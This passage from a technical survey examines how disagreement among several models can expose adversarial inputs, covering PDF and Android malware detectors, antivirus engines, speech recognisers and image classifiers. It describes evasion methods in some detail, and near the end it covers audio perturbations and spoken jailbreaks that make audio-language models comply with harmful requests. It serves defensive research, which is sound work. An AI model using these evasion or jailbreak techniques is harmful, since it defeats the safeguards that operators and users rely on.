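Agreement is 1 when the trees are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. If 900 of the 1,000 trees vote "malicious", *A* is 0.8, and if 600 do, it is 0.2. The verdict is "uncertain" when *A* is below 0.5, which means that *v* is between 25% and 75%. At either end of that range, two trees picked at random disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). *A* measures the same thing as a disagreement score, but it covers many models instead of two and falls as disagreement rises.

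Smutz and Stavrou argue that trees agree on documents similar to the training data because all of them have learned much the same thing about such documents. On unfamiliar documents, each tree extrapolates differently, from its own sample of data and features. When Smutz and Stavrou examined 25 of the trees under nine kinds of attack, nearly every tree did better than average on some attacks and worse on others, so the split votes did not come from a few bad trees.

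### What the uncertain zone costs on ordinary documents

Smutz and Stavrou collected 110,000 PDFs that had passed through a real network by web and email. They labeled the PDFs by scanning them with many antivirus engines months later, when vendors had had time to update their detection. They kept 10,000 for retraining, and the remaining 100,000 included 273 malicious documents.

The test used two versions of PDFrate, one trained on 10,000 publicly listed documents (Contagio) and one trained on more than 100,000 documents whose list is unpublished (University). The Contagio version marked 1,651 benign documents (1.7%) as uncertain or malicious, about six for every malicious document in the traffic. It detected 254 of the 273 malicious documents and marked the other 19 as uncertain. The University version marked 510 benign documents as uncertain or malicious and detected all 273 malicious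 ones.

On this traffic, the uncertain zone caught no malicious documents that a plain majority vote would have missed. All 19 uncertain malicious documents had more than half the votes, and a majority vote would have flagged only 243 benign documents instead of 1,651. The extra false alarms are worthwhile only if the zone helps detect manipulated inputs.

It did help with retraining. Of the 10,000 documents kept back, 200 scored above 25%. Adding just those 200 to the Contagio training data, with correct labels, cut the number of flagged benign documents from 1,651 to 221. Adding 7,500 random documents cut it to 225, and adding all 10,000 cut it to 187.

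Smutz and Stavrou conclude that leaving out the uncertain documents raises the detection rate from 95% to 100% and lowers the false-positive rate from 0.053% to 0.005%. Those figures match the version retrained on all 10,000 documents. But 18 of the 273 malicious documents were among those left out, and someone would still have had to examine them.

### Documents altered to evade the vote

Smutz and Stavrou attacked PDFrate with a tool by Šrndić and Laskov that adds decoy content to a malicious PDF to make its features resemble those of benign documents. The tool tries several candidates on a local copy of PDFrate and keeps the best. The more the attacker knows, the closer the copy is to the original. Each row below covers 100 documents, all of which the Contagio version had confidently detected before the attack.

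| What the attacker knew | Would pass a majority vote | Passed as benign with the uncertain zone | Uncertain | Detected as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

The best-informed attack defeated the majority vote almost completely, but the uncertain zone still caught two-thirds of the documents. Keeping the features secret gave little protection, since the attackers had rebuilt only 135 of the 202 features and could influence only 68, yet their copy gave nearly the same scores as the real PDFrate. Keeping the training data secret helped more. When Smutz and Stavrou submitted the documents from the best-informed attack to the University version, whose training data the attackers did not have, only 7 of the 100 passed.

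Widening the zone catches more attacks but leaves more benign documents undecided. With the University version, a zone from 35% to 65% let 12 of the 100 attack documents pass and left 0.26% of ordinary benign documents uncertain. The standard zone let 7 pass and left 0.46% uncertain. A zone from 10% to 90% stopped all 100 attacks but left 1.27% of benign documents uncertain.

Šrndić and Laskov had not designed the attack to beat an uncertain zone. But it looked for low scores, and a low enough score takes a document out of the zone, so these results are better evidence than a test against an attacker who stops at a score of 50%. The tool chose among a limited number of candidates, however, and a more thorough search, which Smutz and Stavrou did not test, might have done better.

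### A blind spot that every tree shared

Maiorca and colleagues had taken the opposite approach, hiding malicious content in a benign document while changing as little as possible. In their most successful variant, the benign document contained a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed stream. The Contagio version classified 93 of 100 such documents as benign, and the University version classified 81 as benign. Neither version classified any of the 100 as malicious.

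PDFrate's feature extractor does not unpack compressed streams, so all 1,000 trees received the features of a harmless document, and most classified it as harmless. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden PDF and submitted it alone, the two versions gave it scores of 97.6% and 100%. Operational systems usually unpack streams before running PDFrate, so the failure is partly specific to the public website. Still, adding trees could not have prevented it, because they would have received the same features. A second detector with its own extractor might have prevented it.

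In the other two variants, some of the evidence did reach the trees. With the Contagio version, 77 of 100 documents passed when the hidden content was an executable program, and 30 passed when it was JavaScript. With the University version, none passed in either case. Better training data was enough to stop these attacks but did little against the compressed PDF.

### Random features matter more than random data

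A random forest varies both the data and the features that its trees use. To find out which matters, Smutz and Stavrou used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places one boundary between two classes, as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. Another of Šrndić and Laskov's attacks follows an SVM's gradient towards regions full of benign documents. A single SVM gave the altered documents an average probability of only 8.9% of being malicious, so an operator watching its confidence would have noticed nothing unusual.

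Smutz and Stavrou then trained 100 SVMs and counted their votes. When each SVM had all the features but only a random part of the training data, the group flagged none of the altered documents, however large that part was. The results were very different when each SVM had all the training data but only a random part of the features. The figures below are out of 100 documents, and "flagged" means uncertain or malicious.

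| Share of features given to each SVM | Unaltered malicious documents flagged | Benign documents accepted | Altered documents flagged (attacker knew features) | Altered documents flagged (attacker also knew training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

This technique is called feature bagging. It worked well at 10% but lost nearly all its protection at 12.5%. An operator who tuned the group only on unaltered documents would choose 12.5%, because it does slightly better on benign documents.

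Feature bagging probably helps because a model's gradient is zero along any feature it does not use. When each SVM uses 10% of the features, two SVMs share on average only a tenth of theirs, so their gradient similarity should be low. Smutz and Stavrou similarly explain that a document has to imitate benign documents across nearly all the features to fool the whole group. Neither explanation accounts for the sudden collapse between 10% and 12.5%, where the overlap barely changes.

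The attack was computed on a single SVM, so the table shows only how well it transfers to the group. Smutz and Stavrou argue that this kind of attack becomes infeasible against the group because it has no single predictable boundary, but they did not try an attack computed on all 100 SVMs. Even if the models' gradients are orthogonal, the size of the change such an attack needs grows only with the square root of the number of models.

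### New families of Android malware

Smutz and Stavrou also tested the uncertain verdict on malware that was simply new. They used data from Drebin, an Android malware detector built on a linear SVM with over 500,000 features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. They replaced the SVM with a random forest of 1,000 trees and reduced the features to 891. With a majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.06%, slightly worse than the original detector.

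They then removed one malware family at a time from the training data and tested the forest on it. On average, the forest marked 75.2% of the removed family as uncertain and 8.2% as malicious, while Drebin's original SVM detected 50.6%. Some of this gain comes from the forest's more lenient threshold, which also flagged more benign apps. With known families in the training data, the forest marked 4.5% of benign apps as uncertain and 0.35% as malicious, while the SVM had a false-positive rate of 1%.

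Two of the 20 families mostly passed as benign. Drebin's features captured too little of one family for any classifier to detect it reliably. The other was detectable once the training data included it, but otherwise it was too unlike the other families for the trees' votes to split.

### Commercial antivirus engines

Competing antivirus products have much less in common than PDFrate's trees, which share one extractor and one source of training data. Bishop and colleagues took 1,599 malware samples that decoy machines had collected in 2008 and submitted each one daily, for up to 30 days, to 32 products' signature engines, which search files for known patterns. They dropped the six worst engines so that weak products would not exaggerate the benefit of combining engines.

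None of the remaining 26 engines caught every sample every day. But when an alarm from any engine in a group counted as a detection, 80 of the 325 possible pairs (25%) and 1,353 of the 2,600 groups of three (52%) caught every sample every day. No sample got past more than 14 engines on any day, so any group of 15 would have caught everything. Diversity also shortened exposure to new malware, because vendors write signatures at different speeds and a system with several engines is exposed only until the fastest vendor has one. A second engine also helps when the first stops detecting samples it had caught earlier, as some engines did.

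The samples were all malicious, so the study gives no false-positive rate. If any engine can raise the alarm, every engine's false alarms count, so the groups that detect the most malware may also give an operator the most false alarms. The engines were not fully independent, because VirusTotal, the service that ran them, shares submitted samples with all the vendors. Also, nobody had altered the samples to evade a particular engine.

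Salman, Zhao and colleagues ran both missing tests in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, using three very different detectors of Windows malware. MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. EMBER-RF is a random forest that uses summary statistics. The third, ssdeep, is a fuzzy hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when only part of a file changes. Salman and colleagues altered programs to evade each detector without changing what the programs do. The programs altered to evade MalConv cut its detection rate from 80% to 38%, but cut EMBER-RF's only from 77% to 74% and ssdeep's only from 100% to 97%. Attacks on the other two detectors transferred about as poorly.

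They then combined the three detectors in different ways:

| Rule for calling a program malware | Ordinary benign programs flagged | Unaltered malware caught | Altered to evade MalConv | Altered to evade EMBER-RF | Altered to evade ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detector | 39.6% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| At least two | 1.0% | 94.4% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 54.3% |
| All three | 0% | 54.1% | 23.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |

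Treating any disagreement as a sign of malware caught nearly every altered program but flagged two-fifths of the benign ones, mostly because of EMBER-RF's mistakes. A majority vote removed nearly all the false alarms but missed almost half of the programs altered to evade ssdeep. The results also overstate ssdeep's accuracy, because its database contained fingerprints of the same malware used in the test. It was therefore bound to recognise the unaltered files, but in real use it would miss malware that nobody had recorded before. None of the attacks targeted all three detectors together.

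### Neural ensembles

Attackers can compute gradients for a whole ensemble of neural networks. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) examined this threat by subjecting six Android malware detectors to 26 attacks. Its ensembles averaged the networks' outputs instead of checking them for disagreement, so the results measure resistance to attacks, not detection by comparison.

Under the strongest attack on the Drebin data, a plain network caught none of the malware. A single network with adversarial training caught 63%, but an ensemble of five trained the same way caught only 36%. On a second collection, Androzoo, the single network caught 19% and the ensemble 37%. The ensembles also flagged 4% to 5% of benign apps, while the plain network flagged less than 0.5%. Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust. The results under the strongest attack only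 partly support this, because the ensemble did worse than the single network on Drebin, where the single network had done well.

When Li and Li computed the same attack on the other detectors and transferred it to the ensemble, the ensemble caught 97% of the attack samples on Drebin and 94% on Androzoo. The attacker's knowledge of the ensemble affected detection far more than the use of an ensemble did.

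Li and Li also trained an ensemble with an extra term meant to make its members more diverse, but under attack its members' outputs were more correlated than those of the ordinary ensemble (0.56 against 0.40 for one attack, and 0.39 against 0.18 for another). *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) discusses Smutz and Stavrou's uncertain verdict alongside another way of promoting diversity, which trains networks to differ in the labels they rank below the top one. That method can't add diversity when there are only two labels, because only one label is left below the top.

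Li and Li's attack also affected commercial products. They altered 800 malicious apps to evade one of their ensembles and submitted them to VirusTotal. Before the attack, about 99% of the apps had at least 24 detections each. Afterwards, most had fewer than 25, though none evaded every engine. Three well-known products were barely affected, while three others missed many of the altered apps. But the alterations may have broken much of the malware, since only three of the eight apps that had worked in an emulator beforehand still ran.

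Researchers disagree about whether diverse models should vote. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) argue in *DeepTrust* that a combined score helps an attacker, who can lower it gradually without completely fooling any single model. Their system runs neural networks in a fixed order, and the first one whose condition is met decides alone. The networks share the same features and architecture but are trained differently, which gives them different internal representations of an app. DeepTrust won a 2025 Android malware detection contest, with a false-positive rate below 1% and up to 266% better results than the runner-up under attacks on the features. The attacker in that test could query the system without limit and see its confidence scores, but did not know the individual networks.

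Using different features does not guarantee much diversity either. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) reports on 15 classifiers that sort malware into families using three kinds of features. Two classifiers with the same kind of features disagreed on 17% of samples, and two with different kinds disagreed on 22%. The extra diversity improved accuracy only modestly. Such a pair would be impractical for detecting manipulated inputs, because it would flag about a fifth of ordinary samples.

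*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found no single defence that withstood both gradient-guided attacks and attacks that rewrite the program while preserving its structure. It proposes training one model against each kind of attack and flagging a file if either model flags it, but it does not test this design or measure its false-positive rate.

Smutz and Stavrou recommended sending uncertain files to a different, more computationally intensive analysis. Commercial Windows products appear to work similarly, although vendors keep the details secret. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built an open version, OBELISK, in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026). It first checks a file against known signatures, which takes hundredths of a second. A model then examines the file without running it, in a fraction of a second. The system runs the file in isolation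 only if that model's score falls between two thresholds. This run often takes several seconds and lets another model classify the file's behaviour.

This saves a lot of computation, but it makes evasion easier than comparing the models on every file would. The attacker only has to push the first model's score below the lower threshold, because the system then never runs the second model. Ponte and colleagues found that this filtering gave attackers more opportunities, and that training the later model only on the files that got through the filter weakened the system further.

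## Speech recognition: comparing transcripts from several systems

Unlike malware detectors, speech recognisers can output almost any sentence, so if an attack misleads two of them in unrelated ways, their transcripts will almost certainly differ. Zeng and colleagues used this in a detector called MVP-EARS, which borrowed its idea from N-version programming and caught nearly every attack they tried. Recognisers now share much more of their training than they did then, and attacks transfer between some of them.

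### From sound to a similarity score

MVP-EARS uses DeepSpeech 0.1.0, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, as its primary model. Up to three auxiliary recognisers transcribe the same recording. In one test recording, a person hears "I wish you wouldn't", but an attacker has hidden the phrase "a sight for sore eyes" in the sound.

| Recogniser | Transcript |
|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (primary) | A sight for sore eyes |
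| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | I wish you live |
| Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe | I wish you wouldn't. |

Only the primary model output the hidden phrase. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was also wrong, but its transcript differed from the primary model's, so comparing just those two would have exposed the attack.

MVP-EARS first converts each transcript into a phonetic code, which represents how the words sound. Two recognisers that choose "there" and "their" for the same sound then no longer conflict. It compares the primary model's code with each auxiliary model's code using Jaro-Winkler similarity, a standard measure for short strings. For strings *s* and *t*, let *m* be the number of characters that match at roughly the same position, and τ half the number of those that appear in a different order. The Jaro similarity is

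*J* = ⅓ (*m*/|*s*| + *m*/|*t*| + (*m* − τ)/*m*)

and Winkler's version adds a bonus if the first ℓ characters are the same, counting at most four:

*JW* = *J* + 0.1ℓ(1 − *J*)

In ordinary spelling, "wish" and "with" have three matching characters in the same order, so *J* is 0.83. The two shared opening letters raise the score to 0.87. Identical strings score 1.

A small classifier then decides from these scores whether the recording is an attack. Zeng and colleagues tried several similarity measures before choosing this one. With Google and Amazon as auxiliary models, a measure that counts shared words flagged 7.9% of ordinary clips on plain transcripts, but only 0.6% on phonetic codes. The phonetic step made little difference with Jaro-Winkler similarity, because two spellings of one sound usually share most of their letters.

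### Results against an unaware attacker

Zeng and colleagues tested MVP-EARS on 2,400 ordinary clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and 2,400 attacks. A white-box method, which uses the primary model's weights, produced 1,800 of the attacks. A black-box method, which doesn't need the weights, produced the other 600 and could hide only two words per clip. Every attack fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The results below are averages over five rounds of training the classifier on four-fifths of the clips and testing it on the rest.

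| Auxiliary models | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google Cloud Speech | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

Systems with two or three auxiliary models caught at least 99.17% of black-box attacks even when their classifier was trained only on white-box attacks. With any single auxiliary model, a simple threshold, set on ordinary clips to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, caught at least 99.83% of all the attacks.

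The false-positive rates are less certain than they look. A rate of 0.04% is one false alarm in 2,400 ordinary clips, which were clear recordings of people reading aloud. Attacks made up half of the test clips, a far larger share than in normal use. If one clip in 10,000 were an attack, the pair with Google Cloud Speech would raise about 171 false alarms for each attack it caught, and the system with three auxiliary models would raise about four.

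Noisy recordings would probably cause more false alarms. Zeng and colleagues added noise about four times as powerful as the speech to 118 ordinary clips. People could still understand the clips, but the detector flagged more than 90% of them at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The researchers counted these clips as a weak kind of attack because the noise made the recogniser wrong. But a person speaking next to a loud machine could produce the same sort of recording, and an operator would consider that a false alarm.

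### A near-identical auxiliary model and an inaccurate one

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has the same architecture as the primary model, with some changes to the implementation, yet it was a better auxiliary model than Google's system, which differs much more from the primary model. It missed about as many attacks and raised fewer than a quarter as many false alarms, probably because two versions of one program make many of the same ordinary mistakes, and shared mistakes don't make their transcripts differ. Running it in parallel on the same machine added only 0.065 seconds to a transcription that took 8.8 seconds on average.

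Kaldi, an older open-source recogniser, was a bad auxiliary model because it often mistranscribed ordinary speech. With Kaldi, detection accuracy fell below 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Zeng and colleagues concluded that an operator need not worry about how similar the two recognisers are, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. None of the attacks they built to fool both versions of DeepSpeech succeeded. Attacks computed on Kaldi failed even on a copy of Kaldi with one setting changed. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) found that attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence did not transfer even between recognisers with the same architecture, settings, random seed and training data. They attributed this to small random variations in how graphics processors carry out the training.

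The white-box attack is also designed to keep its change to the audio as small as possible, and such attacks hardly transferred in the image tests by Waseda and colleagues. The near-identical pair may therefore have worked partly because the attacks changed the audio only just enough to fool their target, and an attacker can make a larger change.

### Preparing for attacks that fool several recognisers

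Zeng and colleagues expected transferable attacks to appear eventually but had none to train on. They noticed that the classifier receives only the similarity scores, not the sound. If an attack makes the primary model and one auxiliary model output the same hidden phrase, the score for that pair should be as high as it is for an ordinary clip.

They could therefore construct the scores of an attack that nobody had made. To represent an attack that fools DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and Google, they drew Google's score at random from the scores of ordinary clips and drew the scores of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon from those of real attacks. They made 2,400 of these synthetic score vectors for each of the six cases where an attack fools the primary model and one or two of the three auxiliary models.

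A classifier trained only on real attacks caught 99.83% of the vectors with one fooled auxiliary model. With two, it caught between 30% and 65%, depending on which two were fooled. Training on one pair of fooled models could still leave the classifier unable to detect most attacks on another pair. When trained on attacks that fool Google and Amazon, it caught only 10% of those that fool Google and DeepSpeech 0.1.1. When the training data included all three cases with two fooled auxiliary models, the classifier missed only 2.08% of such vectors and caught every real attack, but its false-positive rate was 3.47%, compared with 0.04% before. The rate was higher because a differing transcript from just one recogniser had to trigger an alarm, so an ordinary mistake by any recogniser could cause a false one.

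This test shows how the classifier handles a given pattern of scores, but not whether real attacks would produce that pattern. Each vector is based on the assumption that the remaining recogniser would be affected no more than it was by attacks that didn't target it. A recording that fools two recognisers might well disturb the third in the same direction and raise its score. The test also doesn't measure how hard such recordings are to make, which determines how much protection the detector gives. Zeng and colleagues left out the case in which all four recognisers output the hidden phrase, because its scores would look like those of an ordinary clip.

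### Self-supervised recognisers

The recognisers in these early tests mostly learned from transcribed speech alone. Many later ones start with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from huge amounts of untranscribed speech by predicting parts of the recording that are hidden from it. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts. Wav2Vec2, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM are model families of this kind.

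*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) gave early evidence that attacks can transfer between speech recognisers, which makes comparing their transcripts less reliable. It measured the word error rate against the attacker's intended sentence, counting wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in that sentence. A low rate means that the attack worked. When attacks were transferred between recognisers trained only on transcribed speech, the rate was at least 85%, even for two that shared part of their network. Between two Wav2Vec2 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, it was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other. An attack on a large Wav2Vec2 model also partly worked on a smaller one with different starting weights, with a rate of 63%.

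A stronger attack followed in the same year. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) altered 85 LibriSpeech clips to fool Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT together, then tested the same clips on other recognisers. They defined targeted success as 1 minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, or 0 if that is negative. A score of 80% means roughly that four in five words matched the attacker's sentence.

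| Recogniser receiving the attack | Speech used for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Libri-Light | 80.9% |
| Data2Vec-Large | LibriSpeech | 66.0% |
| Wav2Vec2-Base | LibriSpeech | 55.7% |
| UniSpeech-Sat-Base | LibriSpeech | 50.4% |
| WavLM-Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 21.7% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | CommonVoice | 19.7% |
| Four recognisers without it | None | 5.9% to 7.5% |

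The noise was faint, with about a thousandth of the power of the speech. Pairing HuBERT-XLarge with Data2Vec-Large would have been risky, since both transcripts came close to the attacker's sentence. Either could still have been checked against one of the four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, whose transcripts contained almost none of that sentence. But the attack also garbled those four transcripts, which had word error rates between 63% and 91% against the correct sentence, so a comparison would have flagged the input without giving the operator a usable transcript.

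Louder noise widened the gap, raising the attack's success rate to 95.5% on HuBERT-XLarge and lowering it to 3.5% or less on the four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. Adding a language model, which corrects a transcript towards likely English, raised success on the self-supervised recognisers by 8 to 17 percentage points, because the attacker's sentences were also likely English. An operator who adds a language model to both recognisers to reduce ordinary errors may therefore make them more likely to produce the same wrong transcript.

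### Why pretraining makes attacks transfer

The self-supervised recognisers were also newer, larger and more accurate than those in earlier studies, and any of these differences might have mattered. Olivier and colleagues therefore compared Wav2Vec2 models pretrained on 60,000 hours of speech, on 960 hours, or not at all. They counted matching characters instead of words, a measure on which two unrelated sentences already score 15% to 20%.

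Attacks computed on pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech scored between 25% and 47% on models that had started from other pretrained weights, but only 7% to 11% on models without pretraining. Attacks computed on one model without pretraining scored about 20% on another such model, no better than unrelated text.

Accuracy did not explain the difference. The models without pretraining had word error rates of 9% and 11% on ordinary speech, so Olivier and colleagues added two pretrained models with limited training on transcribed speech, one with only one hour (24.5% error) and one with ten hours (11.1%). Attacks from larger pretrained models still scored 37% to 43% on these. However, attacks computed on the ten-hour model scored no more than 13% on the larger ones, so a weak model is a poor substitute for the target when computing an attack.

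Attacks also transferred between models pretrained with different methods. HuBERT-Large was the best substitute, with scores between 56% and 84% on the other families and sizes in the main comparison. These scores are measured on characters, though, and a shorter attack on a single recogniser often transferred no whole words. The 80.9% came from a long attack on two recognisers at once, which fits the general finding that using several substitutes makes transfer more likely.

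Part of Olivier and colleagues' explanation is that an attack demanding a precise output depends on many learned patterns at once, so it transfers only if the second model has learned most of them. They tested this on small photographs by requiring the attack to fix the order of the top several labels instead of just the top one. As the list grew, transfer fell from over 30% to about 10%, the level of chance, while success on the attacked network stayed above 95%. In speech, they tested an easier target, using five small recognisers that differed only in their random seed. The attack only had to put the word "But" at the start of the transcript. It transferred 18% of the time, whereas attacks with a full sentence had not transferred at all in comparable earlier tests.

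The second step concerns what the models learn. Speech contains a lot of redundant information, and a recogniser trained only to transcribe can succeed with many different subsets of it, so what two such recognisers learn may overlap little. A network trained to predict missing parts of the sound needs nearly all of the information, so two such networks should overlap much more. This is plausible, but Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap directly.

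*SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argued that transfer depends more on how robust the attack is than on how similar the recognisers are. In the tests by Olivier and colleagues, an attack that fitted its substitute model too closely stopped transferring entirely, which supports that view. But a more robust attack still failed on recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, so model similarity also mattered.

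The test with the word "But" points to a weakness in comparing transcripts. A one-word change transfers more easily than a new sentence, and when it doesn't transfer, it lowers the similarity score much less. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MVP-EARS will probably miss an attack whose hidden command resembles what the speaker said. For example, "lock the door" and "unlock the door" sound nearly the same but have opposite meanings.

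### Two recognisers from one public model

Two recognisers are most closely related when both are derived from the same public weights. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of only one attack transfer of this kind, from Kaldi to the Chinese product iFlytek, and they guessed that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned Kaldi model.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether attacks on current public speech recognisers transfer to fine-tuned copies. They fine-tuned four public models, two of them versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed attacks on the originals without querying the copies. The copies' average word error rate against the correct transcript rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attacks still worked on copies fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech.

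In the linear models from the theory section, suppose the primary and auxiliary recognisers are both fine-tuned copies of one public model, each with a gradient similarity of 0.9 to it. Their similarity to each other can then be as low as 0.62 (2 × 0.9² − 1), so the pair may look fairly diverse. But a push of 0.56 along the public model's gradient fools both, which is only 11% more than an attacker needs to fool a single model whose weights they have. This attack requires only the public model, so keeping the copies private does not help.

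Nafez and colleagues did not measure agreement between recognisers, and their attacks aimed for any wrong transcript. Two copies fooled this way could still output different wrong transcripts, which a comparison would catch. Attacks that aim for a particular sentence are a greater danger, and those of Olivier and Raj partly transferred between two models derived from the same weights.

Training can make attacks on the public model transfer less well. When Nafez and colleagues included such attacks in the fine-tuning and took other measures, the average error rate under attack fell to 27.8%, but the rate on ordinary speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. In tests on Polish and Portuguese, attackers who knew the method and used it to train their own substitute model still raised the error rate to between 37% and 49%.

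Attacks on speech models do not always transfer from one model to another. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) examined networks that remove background noise from recordings. Inaudible attacks did not transfer between architectures trained on similar data, or even between three available versions of one network. Attacks computed on several similar networks did only minor damage to another.

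### Whisper and models that accept speech

Whisper learned from a huge collection of transcribed recordings, a different kind of pretraining from that of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on Whisper-small and tested them on recognisers from both other families. Most of the established attacks transferred poorly. A new one, which alters a self-supervised representation of the speech instead of the sound wave, raised the word error rate to 75.4% on Whisper-small, 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on Wav2Vec2 and 39.8% on HuBERT. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT still got more than half the words right, so their transcripts would probably have conflicted with Whisper's, but comparing Whisper-small with Whisper-large looks less promising.

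Transfer also depends on direction. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports stronger transfer from Wav2Vec2 to HuBERT than the reverse. Olivier and colleagues found the opposite for the large versions of both models, with character scores of 72% from HuBERT to Wav2Vec2 and 49% the other way. The two studies used different attacks, so an operator can't assume that the stronger direction for one attack will also be stronger for another.

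Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, take the idea of a near-identical auxiliary model as far as it will go. They run one recogniser several times with the same weights but different numerical precision, meaning that the computer rounds its intermediate results more or less coarsely. The disagreement score is the average word error rate between each pair of the *K* transcripts:

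*D* = 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) × Σ WER(transcript *i*, transcript *j*), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

The detector raises an alarm when *D* is unusually high for ordinary speech. Whisper's word error rate on clean recordings stayed at about 2% at all three precisions, so false alarms should be rare. Another recogniser's error rate doubled from 2.9% to 5.8% at one precision, and the share of sentences with at least one mistake rose from 32% to 59%, so comparing its transcripts would flag many ordinary clips.

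Each version of the model has the same weights rounded to a different precision, so rounding can only disrupt an attack that barely works. Liao and colleagues tested a defence called PVP Vote, which combines the versions' outputs by voting. It cut Whisper-small's error rate from 61% to 46% under one simple attack, but only from 78% to 76% under a stronger one. An attacker who knows about the defence can also compute a single attack against all the precisions together. To counter this, Pizarro and colleagues combine the comparison with a measure of the recogniser's uncertainty, and report that an attacker then has to add clearly audible noise.

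One threat to audio-language models, which take speech as input and answer it directly, is a small change to the sound that makes the model comply with a harmful request. *GRM* (2026) found that such changes usually lost much of their effect on other models. Changes computed on Qwen2.5-Omni were a partial exception. They succeeded 71% and 70% of the time on two other models, but they also made the speech harder to transcribe. A second model may therefore be a useful check against this kind of attack, depending on the pair.

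The other threat is a spoken version of a written jailbreak. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) tested these attacks on models that accept both text and sound. The attacks transferred well across most of the models, with average success rates of 71% and 58% for two methods. Comparing transcripts won't detect them, because the recording contains no hidden phrase and every accurate recogniser outputs the words the attacker spoke.

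## Image classification: adding a second classifier

Comparing an image classifier with a well-chosen second one separates attacked images from ordinary ones almost perfectly when the attacker targets only the first, but much of that protection disappears when the attacker targets both.

### A detector that learns from both models' scores

In *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018), Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues gave the same image to two independently trained classifiers. They passed all the confidence scores (20 numbers when there are ten labels) to a small SVM, which classified the image as an attack or not. They wanted two models with similar accuracy but different structures. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they paired a convolutional network (97.6% accurate) with a simpler fully connected one (96.6%). For the photographs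 of CIFAR-10, they paired VGG16 (92.5%) with ResNet50 (92.0%).

To train the SVM, they took 10,000 images, left about half unaltered and attacked the rest, choosing the target model at random. They strengthened each attack only until that model made a mistake. Four of the seven attacks used the model's gradient, and the other three degraded the image with blur, Gaussian noise or "salt and pepper" noise (scattered black and white pixels). When the SVM was trained and tested on the same attack, it was right 91% to 93% of the time for the gradient attacks and 93% to 98% for the degraded images.

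An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so Monteiro and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks it hadn't been trained on. The table shows each detector's accuracy on unseen gradient attacks. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Attack used to train the detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the other gradient attacks | 78% to 92% | 89% to 93% |
| Salt and pepper | 76% to 91% | 72% to 80% |
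| Gaussian noise | 62% to 89% | 77% to 85% |
| Blur | 54% to 66% | 67% to 80% |

When trained on one gradient attack, the detector mostly generalized to the others. Training on blurred images helped much less, perhaps because blur impairs both networks, while a gradient attack mainly impairs the one it targets.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The reported accuracies and detection rates imply that the CIFAR-10 detectors flagged about 7% to 11% of ordinary images, even though those images came from the data on which the two classifiers had trained. The smallest changes are also probably the easiest to detect by comparing models, although Monteiro and colleagues considered them the hardest. This is because attacks that barely fool their target hardly transfer, as Waseda and colleagues found. Such attacks also leave the targeted model's scores for two labels nearly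 equal, which the SVM could learn to recognise without comparing the models. Monteiro and colleagues did not test a detector that received only one model's scores, so it is unclear how much the second model contributed.

### A second model that learns differently

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, looked for an auxiliary model with a different way of learning, not just a different structure. Their primary model was LeNet, a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. The auxiliary model was a triplet network, which learns from three images at a time: an anchor, another image of the same class and an image of a different class. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training lowers the loss

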